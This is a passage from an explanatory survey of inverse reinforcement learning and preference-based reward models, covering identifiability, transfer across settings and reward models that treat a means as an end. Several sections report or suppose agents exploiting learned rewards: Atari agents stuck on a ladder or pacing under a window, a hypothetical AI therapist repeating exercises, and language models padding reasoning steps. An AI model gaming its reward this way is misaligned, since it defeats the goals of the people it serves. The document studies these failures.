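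Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that the rank condition almost always holds in very large worlds. They fill the table with random probabilities, so that any state can lead directly to any other, and allow for a limited number of obstacles. A maze is very different, because each step leads only to a neighbouring square. Showing that most worlds meet the condition also doesn't help much if meeting it isn't enough for transfer.

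Both papers also blame the training procedure for some of the failures, and this claim may be better supported. Many researchers had trained AIRL's policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience and gives a bonus for varied behaviour. Zhang, Liu and colleagues calculate that the bonus leaves a trace of the old policy in the learned reward. Both papers recommend learning the reward with a different algorithm and using soft actor-critic only when applying that reward in the new setting. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) likewise argues that rewards from adversarial training depend on the policy as well as on the dynamics. Fu and colleagues had noticed a related problem. The discriminator could forget what it had learned about earlier versions of the policy during training, so they kept showing it behaviour from the previous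 20 rounds.

### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

A reward for arriving at the bridge still worked after the change to the junction, which is a reason to let rewards depend on the state, the action and the next state together. But doing so creates a new ambiguity when an action can have several results. A person weighing her options responds only to the average reward over those results, so an observer who sees only her choices can't tell how the reward is divided among the results.

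Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it ends up one square to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with a probability of one third. Suppose we infer from its behaviour that trying to move right is worth 1 on average. Each of the three results might be worth 1, or the straight step might be worth −1 and each diagonal step 2, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 is also 1. If someone then dries the floor, the agent always moves straight. It should still go right under the first reward, but under the second, each step right is worth −1, and if moving left follows the opposite pattern, the agent should go left.

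The straight step could have any value. If it is worth 100, the diagonal steps need only be worth −48.5 each. Skalse and Abate's transfer lemma generalises this. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics and any list of numbers, one for each action in each state, there is another reward that fits the behaviour in the original setting exactly as well as the true one. In the new setting, this reward gives each action whose results have changed, on average, the number on the list. Where the dynamics differ, the original behaviour therefore puts no limit on the learned reward.

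The lemma also applies to the rebuilt junction. At the old junction, turning left never led to the tunnel, so a reward for turning left and arriving at the tunnel could not have affected what the commuter did, and the observer could have given it any value. Recording the bonus as a reward for arriving at the bridge works only if she also assumes that there is no other reward in the tunnel.

The lemma applies when the reward may depend on the next state and behaviour reflects only averages over next states. The second condition holds for the usual models of choice, both perfect and noisy. The first is an assumption about what people might care about, and an observer can decline to make it. If she considers only rewards that depend on the state, or on the state and action, the reward can't vary with the action's result, so this ambiguity disappears. But as Skalse and colleagues note, when each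 action's result is certain, a reward that depends on the state and action can still contain any shaping, which is what went wrong at the junction. Restricting the reward to states removes the shaping too if the linkage condition holds, but then the observer has ruled out preferences about actions before looking at any data.

A slight change in the dynamics can do as much damage as a slight error about them. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics differ at all, even for one action in one state, two rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can be almost exact opposites in the new setting. The same is true if the discount changes. Starting the agent somewhere else is harmless if the dynamics and discount stay the same, as they had already observed.

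These are also worst cases, and a learner that prefers simple rewards may avoid them if the person's real wants are simple. Watching her in a second setting would give the learner more evidence. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations from two sufficiently different settings are enough to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics.

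## Watching the same goal pursued in several settings

Observing a person in a second setting can resolve ambiguity about their goal that remains after the first, but only if the settings differ in the right way. To find out which differences matter, theorists usually start with an ideal observer who already knows the person's whole policy, and assume that the person follows the noisy-choice model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out what such an observer can and can't infer in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

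### What one setting leaves open

If we set the noise parameter α to 1, the noisy-choice model implies this formula for each action in each state:

reward = log(probability of the action) + value of the state − γ × expected value of the next state

The observer knows the probabilities and where each action leads, but not the values. Cao and colleagues proved that whatever values she fills in, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the behaviour she saw and has exactly those values.

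With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k unknown numbers. The behaviour gives only n × (k − 1) independent facts about them, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Take two rooms, A and B, each with a red and a blue button. Red keeps a woman where she is and blue sends her to the other room. Her discount is 0.9. She presses red 71% of the time in room A and blue 71% of the time in room B, so she seems to like room A. A reward of 1 for being in room A predicts exactly these percentages, but so does a reward of 0.9 for pressing red in A or blue in B, with no interest in the rooms at all. Let p be her reward for being in room A and q her reward for making those two presses. Apart from a constant, the rewards that fit are those that satisfy

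q + 0.9 × p = 0.9

An even mixture, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.45, also fits. So does p = −9 and q = 9, which would mean she hates room A but loves pressing the buttons that take her there.

The easiest choice is to give every state the same value, which here means p = 0 and q = 0.9. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly do this, and so treat the person as if she never looked ahead. Everything she did as a means to an end then counts as something she did for its own sake.

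### What a second setting adds

Now swap the wiring, so that red sends her to the other room and blue keeps her where she is. If she wants to be in room A, she will press blue there 71% of the time. If she likes her old presses, she will still press red. Her behaviour now supplies a second equation:

q − 0.9 × p = log(chance of her old button / chance of the other button)

If she presses blue in room A 71% of the time, the right-hand side is −0.9, so p = 1 and q = 0. If she presses each button half the time, the right-hand side is 0, so p = 0.5 and q = 0.45.

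The same approach works for any two settings in which the person has the same reward. Write the formula for the reward once for each setting, set the two versions equal and move everything the observer has seen to the right:

(value of the state − γ × expected next value) in setting 1 − (the same) in setting 2 = log(probability in setting 2 / probability in setting 1)

There is one such equation for each action in each state. The unknowns are the values, one for each state in each of the two settings. The observer can never find all of them, because adding the same amount to every reward changes the values but not the behaviour. At most 2 × (number of states) − 1 of the equations can therefore be independent. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that she can recover the reward up to a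 constant if and only if the number of independent equations, which is the rank of the table of coefficients, equals this maximum. Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but it was harder to check.

For the two rooms, the required rank is 3. These are the coefficients when the observer sees the original wiring once and the swapped wiring once:

| | Value of A, original | Value of B, original | Value of A, swapped | Value of B, swapped |
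|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red in A | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Red in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Blue in A | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Blue in B | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The two red rows add up to 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, and so do the two blue rows. Any three rows therefore determine the fourth, but no two determine a third, so the rank is 3 and the observer can identify the reward.

If she watches the original wiring twice instead, the first row becomes 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0, and the last two columns are always the negatives of the first two. The rank is 2. From the equations she learns only that the values were the same on both occasions, which she already knew.

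*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this failure in terms of shaping. It points out that two settings can't identify the reward if some shaping in the first changes it in the same way as some other shaping in the second. Bonuses that cancel out in both settings don't affect behavior in either, so observing that behavior can't reveal them.

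Rolland and colleagues found that modest differences can be enough. They generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. A grid of 100 squares also met the condition when they replaced 20% of the agent's moves with random steps in one setting and 40% in the other.

Observing two people with the same reward but different patience can serve the same purpose, even in a single setting. Suppose the woman's discount were 0.5 instead of 0.9. She would then press red in room A 62% of the time if she cared only about that room, but still 71% of the time if she cared only about the presses. In practice, an observer rarely knows how much two people discount the future or whether they want the same things.

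### What no change of setting reveals

Some preferences stay hidden however many settings the observer sees. Suppose the commuter gains 100 from every sunny day. She gains it whether she takes the bridge, takes the tunnel or stays at home, so it never affects what she does. Watching her in a sunnier town doesn't reveal the preference unless she chose the town. If she carries an umbrella, we learn that she would rather be dry than wet when it rains, but not whether she minds the rain itself.

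Rolland and colleagues proved this for any exogenous variable, meaning one that develops independently of the person's actions and everything else in the setting. The gap matters only if someone can influence the variable, as a helper could by finding the commuter a job in another climate.

Assuming more about the reward can close the gap. Rolland and colleagues used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model had 400 states, so the rank needed to be 799, but it was only 552. When they assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, capital and investment, they could identify the weights exactly. This assumption rules out owners who enjoy a boom for its own sake.

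### When partial knowledge is enough

A helper needs to know only enough about the reward to act well in the setting where it will work. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this. If also watching the person in the new setting would not narrow down the possible rewards any further, then any reward that fits the old settings also leads to the right behaviour in the new one.

One experiment tested this on a grid where wind blows the agent an extra step in a random direction. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so nobody could identify the full reward. But after observing four experts, each facing a different mix of winds, observing more revealed nothing further about the reward. A reward that fitted these four experts then led to the right behaviour under a new mix.

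These tests give yes-or-no answers and assume that the observer knows the person's exact probabilities. With real data, a setting that differs only slightly from the first may pass the test and still be nearly useless. Suppose that, instead of swapping the buttons, we make each one have the other's effect 1% of the time. The rank is still 3, but a woman who cares only about room A would now press red there 70.7% of the time, and one who cares only about the presses would do so 71.1% of the time. We would need to observe roughly 60,000 presses to tell them apart with any confidence.

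Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one. Their example also has two rooms and two buttons. In the first setting, the buttons don't affect where the person goes. In the second, one button has a slight effect in one room, and the rank condition holds however slight that effect is. The person likes one of the rooms but can do almost nothing to get there, so a learner that inferred she disliked it would explain her behaviour almost perfectly. In a third setting where the buttons work, this learner would take her out of the room she likes whenever it could.

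They propose to measure how different two settings are by an angle. Each setting leaves some changes to the reward undetectable, and we can picture these changes as a plane. If two planes are nearly parallel, a large error in the reward can be almost invisible in both settings. The wider the angle, the less room there is for such errors. Every setting leaves the constant open, so the smallest angle between the planes is always zero, and the second smallest is the one that matters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a limit on the loss in any new setting that is proportional to

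error in explaining the demonstrations / sin²(half the second angle)

When the angle is small, halving it makes this limit about four times as large. In the experiments, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. A stronger wind widened the angle, and the learned rewards then worked better under a south wind and in a grid where the controls had changed places. But the limits can be very loose, especially if the person looks far ahead or rarely makes mistakes.

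They also proved that a reward learned from only one setting will still work reasonably well in a new setting if the two are similar enough, meaning that even the largest angle is small. A helper therefore needs to have seen either settings that differ a lot from each other or one that differs little from where it will work.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider one old setting and one new one, but allow them to be quite different. To remove the ambiguity, they assume the observer knows the average reward in each state under some reference way of behaving, much as economists often give a baseline option a value of zero. They then prove limits on the loss in the new setting, provided the data cover the situations that matter there. They recommend solving the equations for both settings together, because errors in the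 old setting then do less damage than if the learner first fixes a reward and then plans with it. Their results in a simulator of sepsis treatment were consistent with this.

The inferred reward then depends on the baseline. If we assume that pressing red is worth 0 in both rooms, the only reward that fits is p = −9 and q = 9. After the swap, a helper using this reward would take the woman to room B and keep her there, even if she had only ever wanted to be in room A. The guarantees of Hao and colleagues cover errors that come from limited data, but not this error, which comes from the assumed baseline.

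An observer with no baseline and no second setting can still try to choose sensibly among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits. Others prepare for the worst reward that fits, which can make them too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer a third approach, which minimizes the average loss over the rewards that fit. The average depends on how much weight each reward gets, and they show that even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour before the observer has seen any. Averaging is a reasonable way to act under ignorance, but it gives the observer no new information about what the person wants.

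### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can choose the settings may learn much faster. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) imagine a person who faces a series of tasks. Each task has its own reward, which the observer knows, but the person also brings lasting concerns to all of them, such as staying healthy and not breaking the law. The observer tries to infer these concerns and assumes that they depend only on the state.

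If the learner chooses the tasks, it can measure the reward a person gets from being in each place. In every place, a task gives her a choice between staying and going to a reference place worth 0, with a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays despite a penalty of 0.5, being there is worth at least 0.5 to her. The next task tries a penalty of 0.75, and so on, halving the range of possible rewards each time. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01. The number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of places, because one demonstration shows her choice in every place. But the method only works if she never makes mistakes and values the bonuses and penalties exactly as the learner supposes.

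More often, the learner can't choose its tasks. In Amin and colleagues' method for this case, the learner acts first, and the person shows it what to do only when its plan falls short by more than some tolerance. If the tasks repeat, the learner learns nothing new about her reward, but it can copy what she showed it before. If it makes a mistake on an unfamiliar task, her correction rules out about half of the range of rewards it had considered possible. This limits the total number of mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

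Their formula sets a high limit, about 26,000 mistakes for 49 places and a tolerance of 0.1, and any one of them could be serious. The learner may also never find out what the person values. It could serve her well for years with a wrong idea of her reward, until a new kind of task exposes the error.

Villin and colleagues study a learner that can choose from a fixed list of settings but can't design its own. Their method estimates how much a demonstration in each setting would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, then chooses the setting with the highest estimate for the next demonstration. These estimates require a rough idea of the reward, so the method begins by going through the settings in turn.

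They proved that the loss in a new setting has two parts. The first is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. It doesn't depend on how many settings are on the list, because the method doesn't waste demonstrations on near-duplicates. The second comes from features of the reward that matter in the new setting but that no setting on the list can reveal. Only a better list can reduce this second part, however many demonstrations there are.

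They tested the method on 100 random mazes of 49 squares, each with the same three goals but different walls. A version that skipped the opening round needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that went through the mazes in turn and saw 100. The version with the opening round caught up after about 60.

The method often chose mazes in which walls cut off all the goals. In a maze that the expert can solve, she heads for a goal, and each square on her way might be a means or something she enjoys for its own sake. When she can't reach any goal, no square can be a means to one, so if she wanders at random, the observer learns that she has no preference among the squares. The commuter's public holiday was the same kind of test.

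A second experiment tested the rewards in 1,000 settings the learner had never seen. These were random problems with 20 states and five actions, not mazes. The learner had 100 demonstrations and a list of ten settings. In some runs the ten settings were all about equally different from each other, and in others they included both near-duplicates and outliers. The table shows the loss in the worst of the 1,000 settings, multiplied by 100.

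| How the learner used its 100 demonstrations | Equally different settings | Unevenly different settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most informative setting every time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Went through the list first, then chose | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Went through the list throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copied behaviour from one setting | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned a reward from one setting | 18.18 | 24.36 |

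Choosing the settings well made little difference when they were all about equally informative, but it reduced the loss by about a third when they were not. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single setting did worse in new settings than copying what the expert had done, even though transfer is the main reason for learning a reward.

### Habits that follow people into the next setting

Most of these results assume that the observer knows where each action leads. Hao and colleagues estimate this from recorded moves in both settings, and their limits on the loss allow for the resulting error. In the rank test, a small error of this kind can make a useless pair of settings appear to pass, so Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety. For the two rooms with swapped wiring, the observer can be sure of the rank as long as no button does the wrong thing more than about 5% of the time.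 The person also has to know where the buttons lead. If she hasn't heard about the swap, the observer will conclude from the equations that she likes pressing her old buttons.

The results also assume that she chooses almost as well as she could, with a known amount of randomness. Villin and colleagues extended their guarantees to people who are slightly mistaken about the task or who choose more or less randomly than the learner assumes. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour would, but some error remains however many demonstrations the learner sees. The extension still requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains what she does in every setting.

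Habits can break this requirement. Suppose the woman wants only to be in room A, with p = 1 and q = 0, and has used the original wiring for years. After the swap, half of her presses are deliberate and half follow her old routine. In room A, she presses blue on 71% of the deliberate occasions and 29% of the habitual ones, an average of 50%. The equations give p = 0.5 and q = 0.45, so the observer concludes that she cares half as much about the room as she does, and that she enjoys pressing the buttons.

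The observer can't detect this from the data, because the equations have an exact solution. A third setting might not help either. If both buttons did the same thing, the observer would predict from the inferred reward that she presses red in room A 61% of the time. With half of her presses still habitual, the actual rate would be about 60.5%.

Comparing people who met the settings in different orders can expose the mistake. A second woman with the same wishes might have lived with the swapped wiring first, and she would then bring the opposite habit to the original wiring. The equations would again give p = 0.5, but now q = −0.45, as if she disliked the presses that the first woman seemed to enjoy. An observer who saw both women, and had reason to think they wanted the same things, could tell that the apparent liking for particular buttons came from their histories. Averaging the two results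 would remove this apparent liking but would still understate how much the women care about room A.

Waiting may also help. If the first woman eventually gets used to the new wiring and presses blue in room A 71% of the time, no single reward will fit both her early and her later behaviour there. The observer then knows that something other than the wiring has changed, but not whether it was her habits, her beliefs or what she wants. The wait may be long, since the shoppers who moved to another state were still adjusting decades later. The equations don't specify how soon after each change to start counting a person's choices, so an observer who wants evidence from one person in several settings has to decide that herself.

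## Reward models that treat a means as an end

The observers described so far watch people act, but developers of AI systems more often let a machine act and ask people which of two attempts they prefer. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour, such as a good backflip, but can't do it themselves or write down what makes it good. A program uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour. The machine then learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Whether the reward model captures what people want for its own sake depends on what the program assumes about how people choose.

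### Two ways to score a clip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

The method assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip:

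score of a clip = sum of the rewards in it

They then choose between the clips as in the noisy-choice model with α = 1, so if clip A scores 2 points more than clip B, they choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In practice, people also consider where a clip is heading. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, so it receives a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the treasure, and the other shows it taking one step away. The totals are −2 and −1, so the second clip has the higher total, but most people would prefer the first because the robot is getting closer. Similarly, someone who watches a few moves of a chess game will judge them by the position they lead to, even if she only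 cares about winning.

A choice model that allows for this replaces the reward of the final state with its value:

score of a clip = sum of the rewards before the final state + value of the final state

This value depends on what the person expects to happen next. There is some evidence that people look ahead. Christiano and colleagues' labellers, judging clips from the car-racing game Enduro, rewarded any progress towards overtaking, even before a car had been passed. Knox and colleagues (2022) also found that a model that takes account of where a clip starts and ends explained human choices better than the sum of rewards did.

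### How the value function ends up as the reward

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked what happens when people look ahead but the program assumes that they only add up rewards. Suppose a person chooses between two clips that start in the same state and last one step. The starting state's reward is the same for both, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two ending states, but the program attributes it to those states' rewards.

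The learned reward then provably equals the value function, up to a constant. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward that depends only on the state, and comparisons that link every state to every other through chains of shared starting points. Links of the same kind allowed AIRL to recover the true reward from demonstrations, but here they guarantee that the model learns the value function instead.

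A world with three states shows how much damage this can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has reward 0. At each step there, it can try to move to a stepping stone, which has reward −1, and it succeeds with probability 0.01. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move on to the goal, which has reward 100. Every action in the goal state returns it to the common state.

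If the agent always tries to move on, an average round takes 102 steps: 100 in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the agent gets by staying on the stepping stone forever.

Suppose the reward model gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 and gets the other two states right. A full round earns a proxy reward of 105, or 1.03 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, so an agent that maximizes the proxy stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step.

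The error doesn't have to be that large. A formula in the extended version of Marklund and colleagues' paper shows when staying becomes the better option. With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 for the stepping stone is enough. We can use the states' values to work out how little confusion of reward and value this takes. Because the task never ends, a state's value includes only what the agent earns beyond its long-run average. Starting from the stepping stone, the agent earns 99 in two steps, while two average steps earn 1.94, so the stepping stone is worth 97.06 more than the common state. The goal is worth 100 − 0.97 = 99.03 more than the common state.

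| | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.06 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 |

A proxy made of 94% reward and 6% value gives the stepping stone its 5 points. Mixing in slightly more than 2% value is enough to trap the agent.

The standard fit can replace reward with value completely. Suppose a person compares a clip that moves from the stepping stone to the goal with one that stays on the stepping stone. The values differ by only 1.97, because an agent that stays can still reach the goal one step later, so she chooses the goal about 88% of the time. A program that assumes she is adding up rewards infers that the goal is 1.97 better than the stepping stone, when the true difference is 101. When value replaces reward completely, even a modest reward at the goal can cause the agent to get stuck. With a 0.01 chance of leaving the common state, this happens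 whenever the goal's true reward is more than about 1.01.

### When a small confusion is costly

According to Marklund and colleagues, a setting is sensitive to this confusion if it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose reward is well below average.

They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often asks a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing her hands, for a minute at first, then for longer periods. A reward model fitted to choices between therapy transcripts would probably reward the short abstentions because they lead towards a cure. But the therapist gets no more reward from a patient once she is cured and leaves, so it could collect more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

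The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state world, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be much more general. They define confusion as an exact weighted average of reward and value, and acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to fit this definition. Longer clips show more of the actual rewards, so the standard fit produces a mixture of reward and value rather than the value function alone.

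The learned reward can also depend on which clips people see. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions, the first with reward 0 and the second with reward 0.5. If the clips mostly show the first action leading to a state worth 1 and the second leading to a state worth −1, people will usually prefer the first clip, and the standard fit will wrongly give the first action the higher reward.

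### The agent on the ladder

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games, using comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. They normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned. In one experiment, they instead froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the games, the new agents did much worse than the originals. As training went on, their reward from the model rose while their game scores collapsed.

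One of these games was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A video accompanying the paper shows an agent climbing to the top and staying there. The learned reward is high as the agent climbs. In Private Eye, another agent paces back and forth under a window where a suspect is hiding, and rarely jumps up to catch him. The learned reward itself was wrong here, whereas some other game agents hoard keys even after training on a correct reward.

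Marklund and colleagues present the ladder as an early case of reward models confusing reward with value. It does resemble their stepping stone, but people looking ahead probably didn't cause it. The frozen reward models apparently came from runs in which a program compared the clips and always chose the one that scored more points, regardless of what might follow. A more likely cause is poorly timed rewards. A clip in which the agent gets the key may also show the end of the climb, and the comparison doesn't indicate which moment earned the points. Ibarz and colleagues also blame imprecisely timed rewards for making the frozen models exploitable.

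In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained robots using a reward model learned from 1,400 comparisons. These robots did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had rewarded any behaviour that usually came before high reward. Marklund and Van Roy take this as a sign that people anticipate rewards, but the comparisons came from a program rather than people. A reward model can therefore treat a means as an end even when nobody has anticipated rewards, and a better model of human choice would not by itself prevent this.

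Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human labellers are better evidence that people's judgements can cause the problem. The researchers told the labellers to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because it could then make an easy hit after the restart. In other clips, labellers seemed to favour agents that were exploring in a promising direction, and the agents got stuck repeating fruitless movements.

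Rewarding progress towards a goal can also help. In Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' agent learned to play better from people who gave credit for progress towards overtaking than it did from the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. Otherwise, people saw the new behaviour in later clips and marked it down. This continued feedback protects the agent's users as long as someone keeps watching and can tell from a short clip that the behaviour won't lead to the goal.

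### Exact and approximate advantages

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a related but less harmful mistake. It assumes that people judge a clip by the decisions made in it. An action's advantage compares it with the best action available, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse one has a negative advantage. If people add up advantages but the program assumes they add up rewards, the reward model learns the advantages.

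In the three-state world, moving on always has advantage 0, staying in the common state has advantage −0.97, and staying on the stepping stone has advantage −1.97. An agent that receives these advantages as rewards correctly keeps moving. Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, no policy can total more than 0, and an agent reaches 0 only by choosing a best action every time. Because exact advantages are a form of shaping, the agent gets credit for reaching the stepping stone but loses it when it leaves, and it can't earn the credit repeatedly by staying. Using exact advantages as rewards is safe only while the dynamics stay the same, as the example of the commuter's rebuilt junction showed.

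Whether a program learns values or advantages may depend more on the form of the reward model than on the people comparing the clips. If two clips start in the same state and each action has only one possible result, people who look ahead make exactly the same choices as people who add up advantages. A reward model that takes only states as input has to fit these choices using the states where the clips end, so it learns values. One that also takes actions as input can learn advantages instead. Ibarz and colleagues left actions out of their reward model. Restricting the reward to states removed unwanted shaping when AIRL learned from demonstrations, but it makes the confusion of means with ends worse when a program learns from these comparisons.

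Learned advantages are never exact, however. Adding the same number to every advantage doesn't change the predicted choice between clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't show whether the best action in each state really scores 0. When a task can end, an agent will circle forever instead of finishing if some loop has a positive total advantage. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish as soon as it can, even when it should carry on.

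Knox and colleagues tested this prediction on 90 small grid worlds with simulated choices. They compared two agents: one chose the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, and the other treated the advantages as rewards to collect over time. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop predicted which agent would do better. Adding clips that continued after the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every further step, reduced the error by bringing the best advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average, but warn that it often gives agents an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing the task.

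### Fitting goals and beliefs separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose to learn two functions from the same choices, a reward and a value for the final state. The reward represents what the person wants, and the value represents what she believes will happen next. Those beliefs may be wrong. For example, she might think that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, beside the treasure, and so prefer the clip in which it steps left. A program that had a correct model of the robot's movements and interpreted her choice as an advantage would infer that she wanted the robot to be on the left. With a separate value function, the program can attribute her choice to a high value for the left edge and leave the reward at the treasure.

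A person's choices can show whether she values the stepping stone for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose one clip shows the agent spending two steps in the common state and then reaching the stepping stone, and another shows it on the stepping stone throughout. Both clips end in the same state, so whatever she expects to happen next cancels out. Before that final state, the first clip earns 0 and the second −2. She prefers the first about 88% of the time, which shows that she dislikes the stepping stone for its own sake. If every pair of clips ends in the same state, even the standard fit gets this right.

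Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other thought it would come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the method recovered nearly the same reward from both. When it used only pairs of paths that ended in different places, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It needed more comparisons when the person's values were larger relative to her rewards. Pairs that ended in the same place made learning faster.

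The proof that this works relies on several assumptions:

- A reward for each state and action captures what the person wants from the whole future.
- She judges every clip by the same picture of how events will continue, and this depends only on where the clip ends.
- She believes that what happens in a clip has no permanent effect on the long run.
- The program can learn her preferences between clips of all kinds, including clips that start in different places.

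Some of these assumptions are doubtful. A person who sees a robot move skilfully may expect more of it afterwards than of a clumsy one in the same place. If the robot destroys the treasure in a clip, the effect is permanent. The person also has to see everything that matters to her in the clip. She doesn't have to look ahead, though. If she only adds up the rewards, the method can set all the final values to zero and still recover what she wants. If she judges by advantages, it recovers a usable reward only when her beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

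One could also try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores ways to get people to judge clips as the program assumes they do. Instructions alone may not be enough, since Ibarz and colleagues told their labellers to judge only outcomes, and the labellers still rewarded means.

### Language models

Developers have also trained chatbots such as ChatGPT on human comparisons. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, the reward model scores a whole response, and training treats each response as if the conversation ended there. A chatbot trained this way gets only one score, so it can't gain by returning repeatedly to a promising position. If people's judgements reflect advantages, the response with the highest score is still the right one to choose. This may be why the standard fit has worked so well for chatbots even if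 its account of human choice is wrong. A system that learned to collect such scores over a long task could gain by returning to promising positions instead of finishing the task.

Scores for single steps of reasoning carry a similar risk. Some developers label a step by letting the model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels depend on how the reasoning is likely to continue, although developers often use them as rewards for the step itself. Such a label is a value in the terms used here, and if training added the labels up, a model could get more reward by writing many promising steps than by reaching the answer.

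Kim and colleagues instead train a language model on how far each step falls short of the best alternative, and report better results on math problems and human preference data. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that people add up the rewards in a clip and estimate how well the system they are watching will do afterwards. Their method did better than the alternatives in most of their tests on simulated robots and a language model. The method trains the system directly on people's choices, without a reward model, so it produces no separate record of what people want that a developer could use in another setting. Better scores on these tasks also don't show whether a system has stopped confusing means with ends.

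Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to study how the confusion shows up in real settings and how to reduce it. Their separate fit has worked on 25 squares with simulated people whose choices followed its assumptions exactly, a much simpler setting than a language model with real users. Chatbot comparisons would also be difficult data for it. People usually compare two responses to the same prompt, and different responses leave the conversation in different states, so the expectations don't cancel. Because both responses start from the same state, a change in the final values can also offset a shaping term added to the reward, leaving every predicted choice the same. The learned reward might then work in conversations like those people had judged, but reward the wrong actions once the setting changed.

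## The brake light: causal and invariance methods

A program that learns to drive by copying a human might learn to brake only when the brake light on the dashboard is on. In the recordings this rule is almost always right, because the light comes on when the driver presses the pedal and stays on until she releases it. When the program drives by itself, nobody has pressed the pedal, so the light is off and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, compare this program with one that learns from the same recordings with the dashboard masked. The second program has to rely on the view through the windscreen and drives well, so the extra information made the first program worse.

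They call this mistake causal misidentification, and later papers usually call it causal confusion. The learner treats something that merely accompanies an action as one of its causes. A reward learner can make the same mistake and so misjudge which features of a situation a person cares about at all.

The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also cite results from a realistic driving simulator. Wang and colleagues trained some programs to drive with a record of the car's recent path and others without it. The programs with the record better predicted the driver's actions in new recordings, but when they drove in the simulator, they went about half as far and had about twice as many collisions. The recent path shows what the driver has just done, which is usually a good guide to what she does next.

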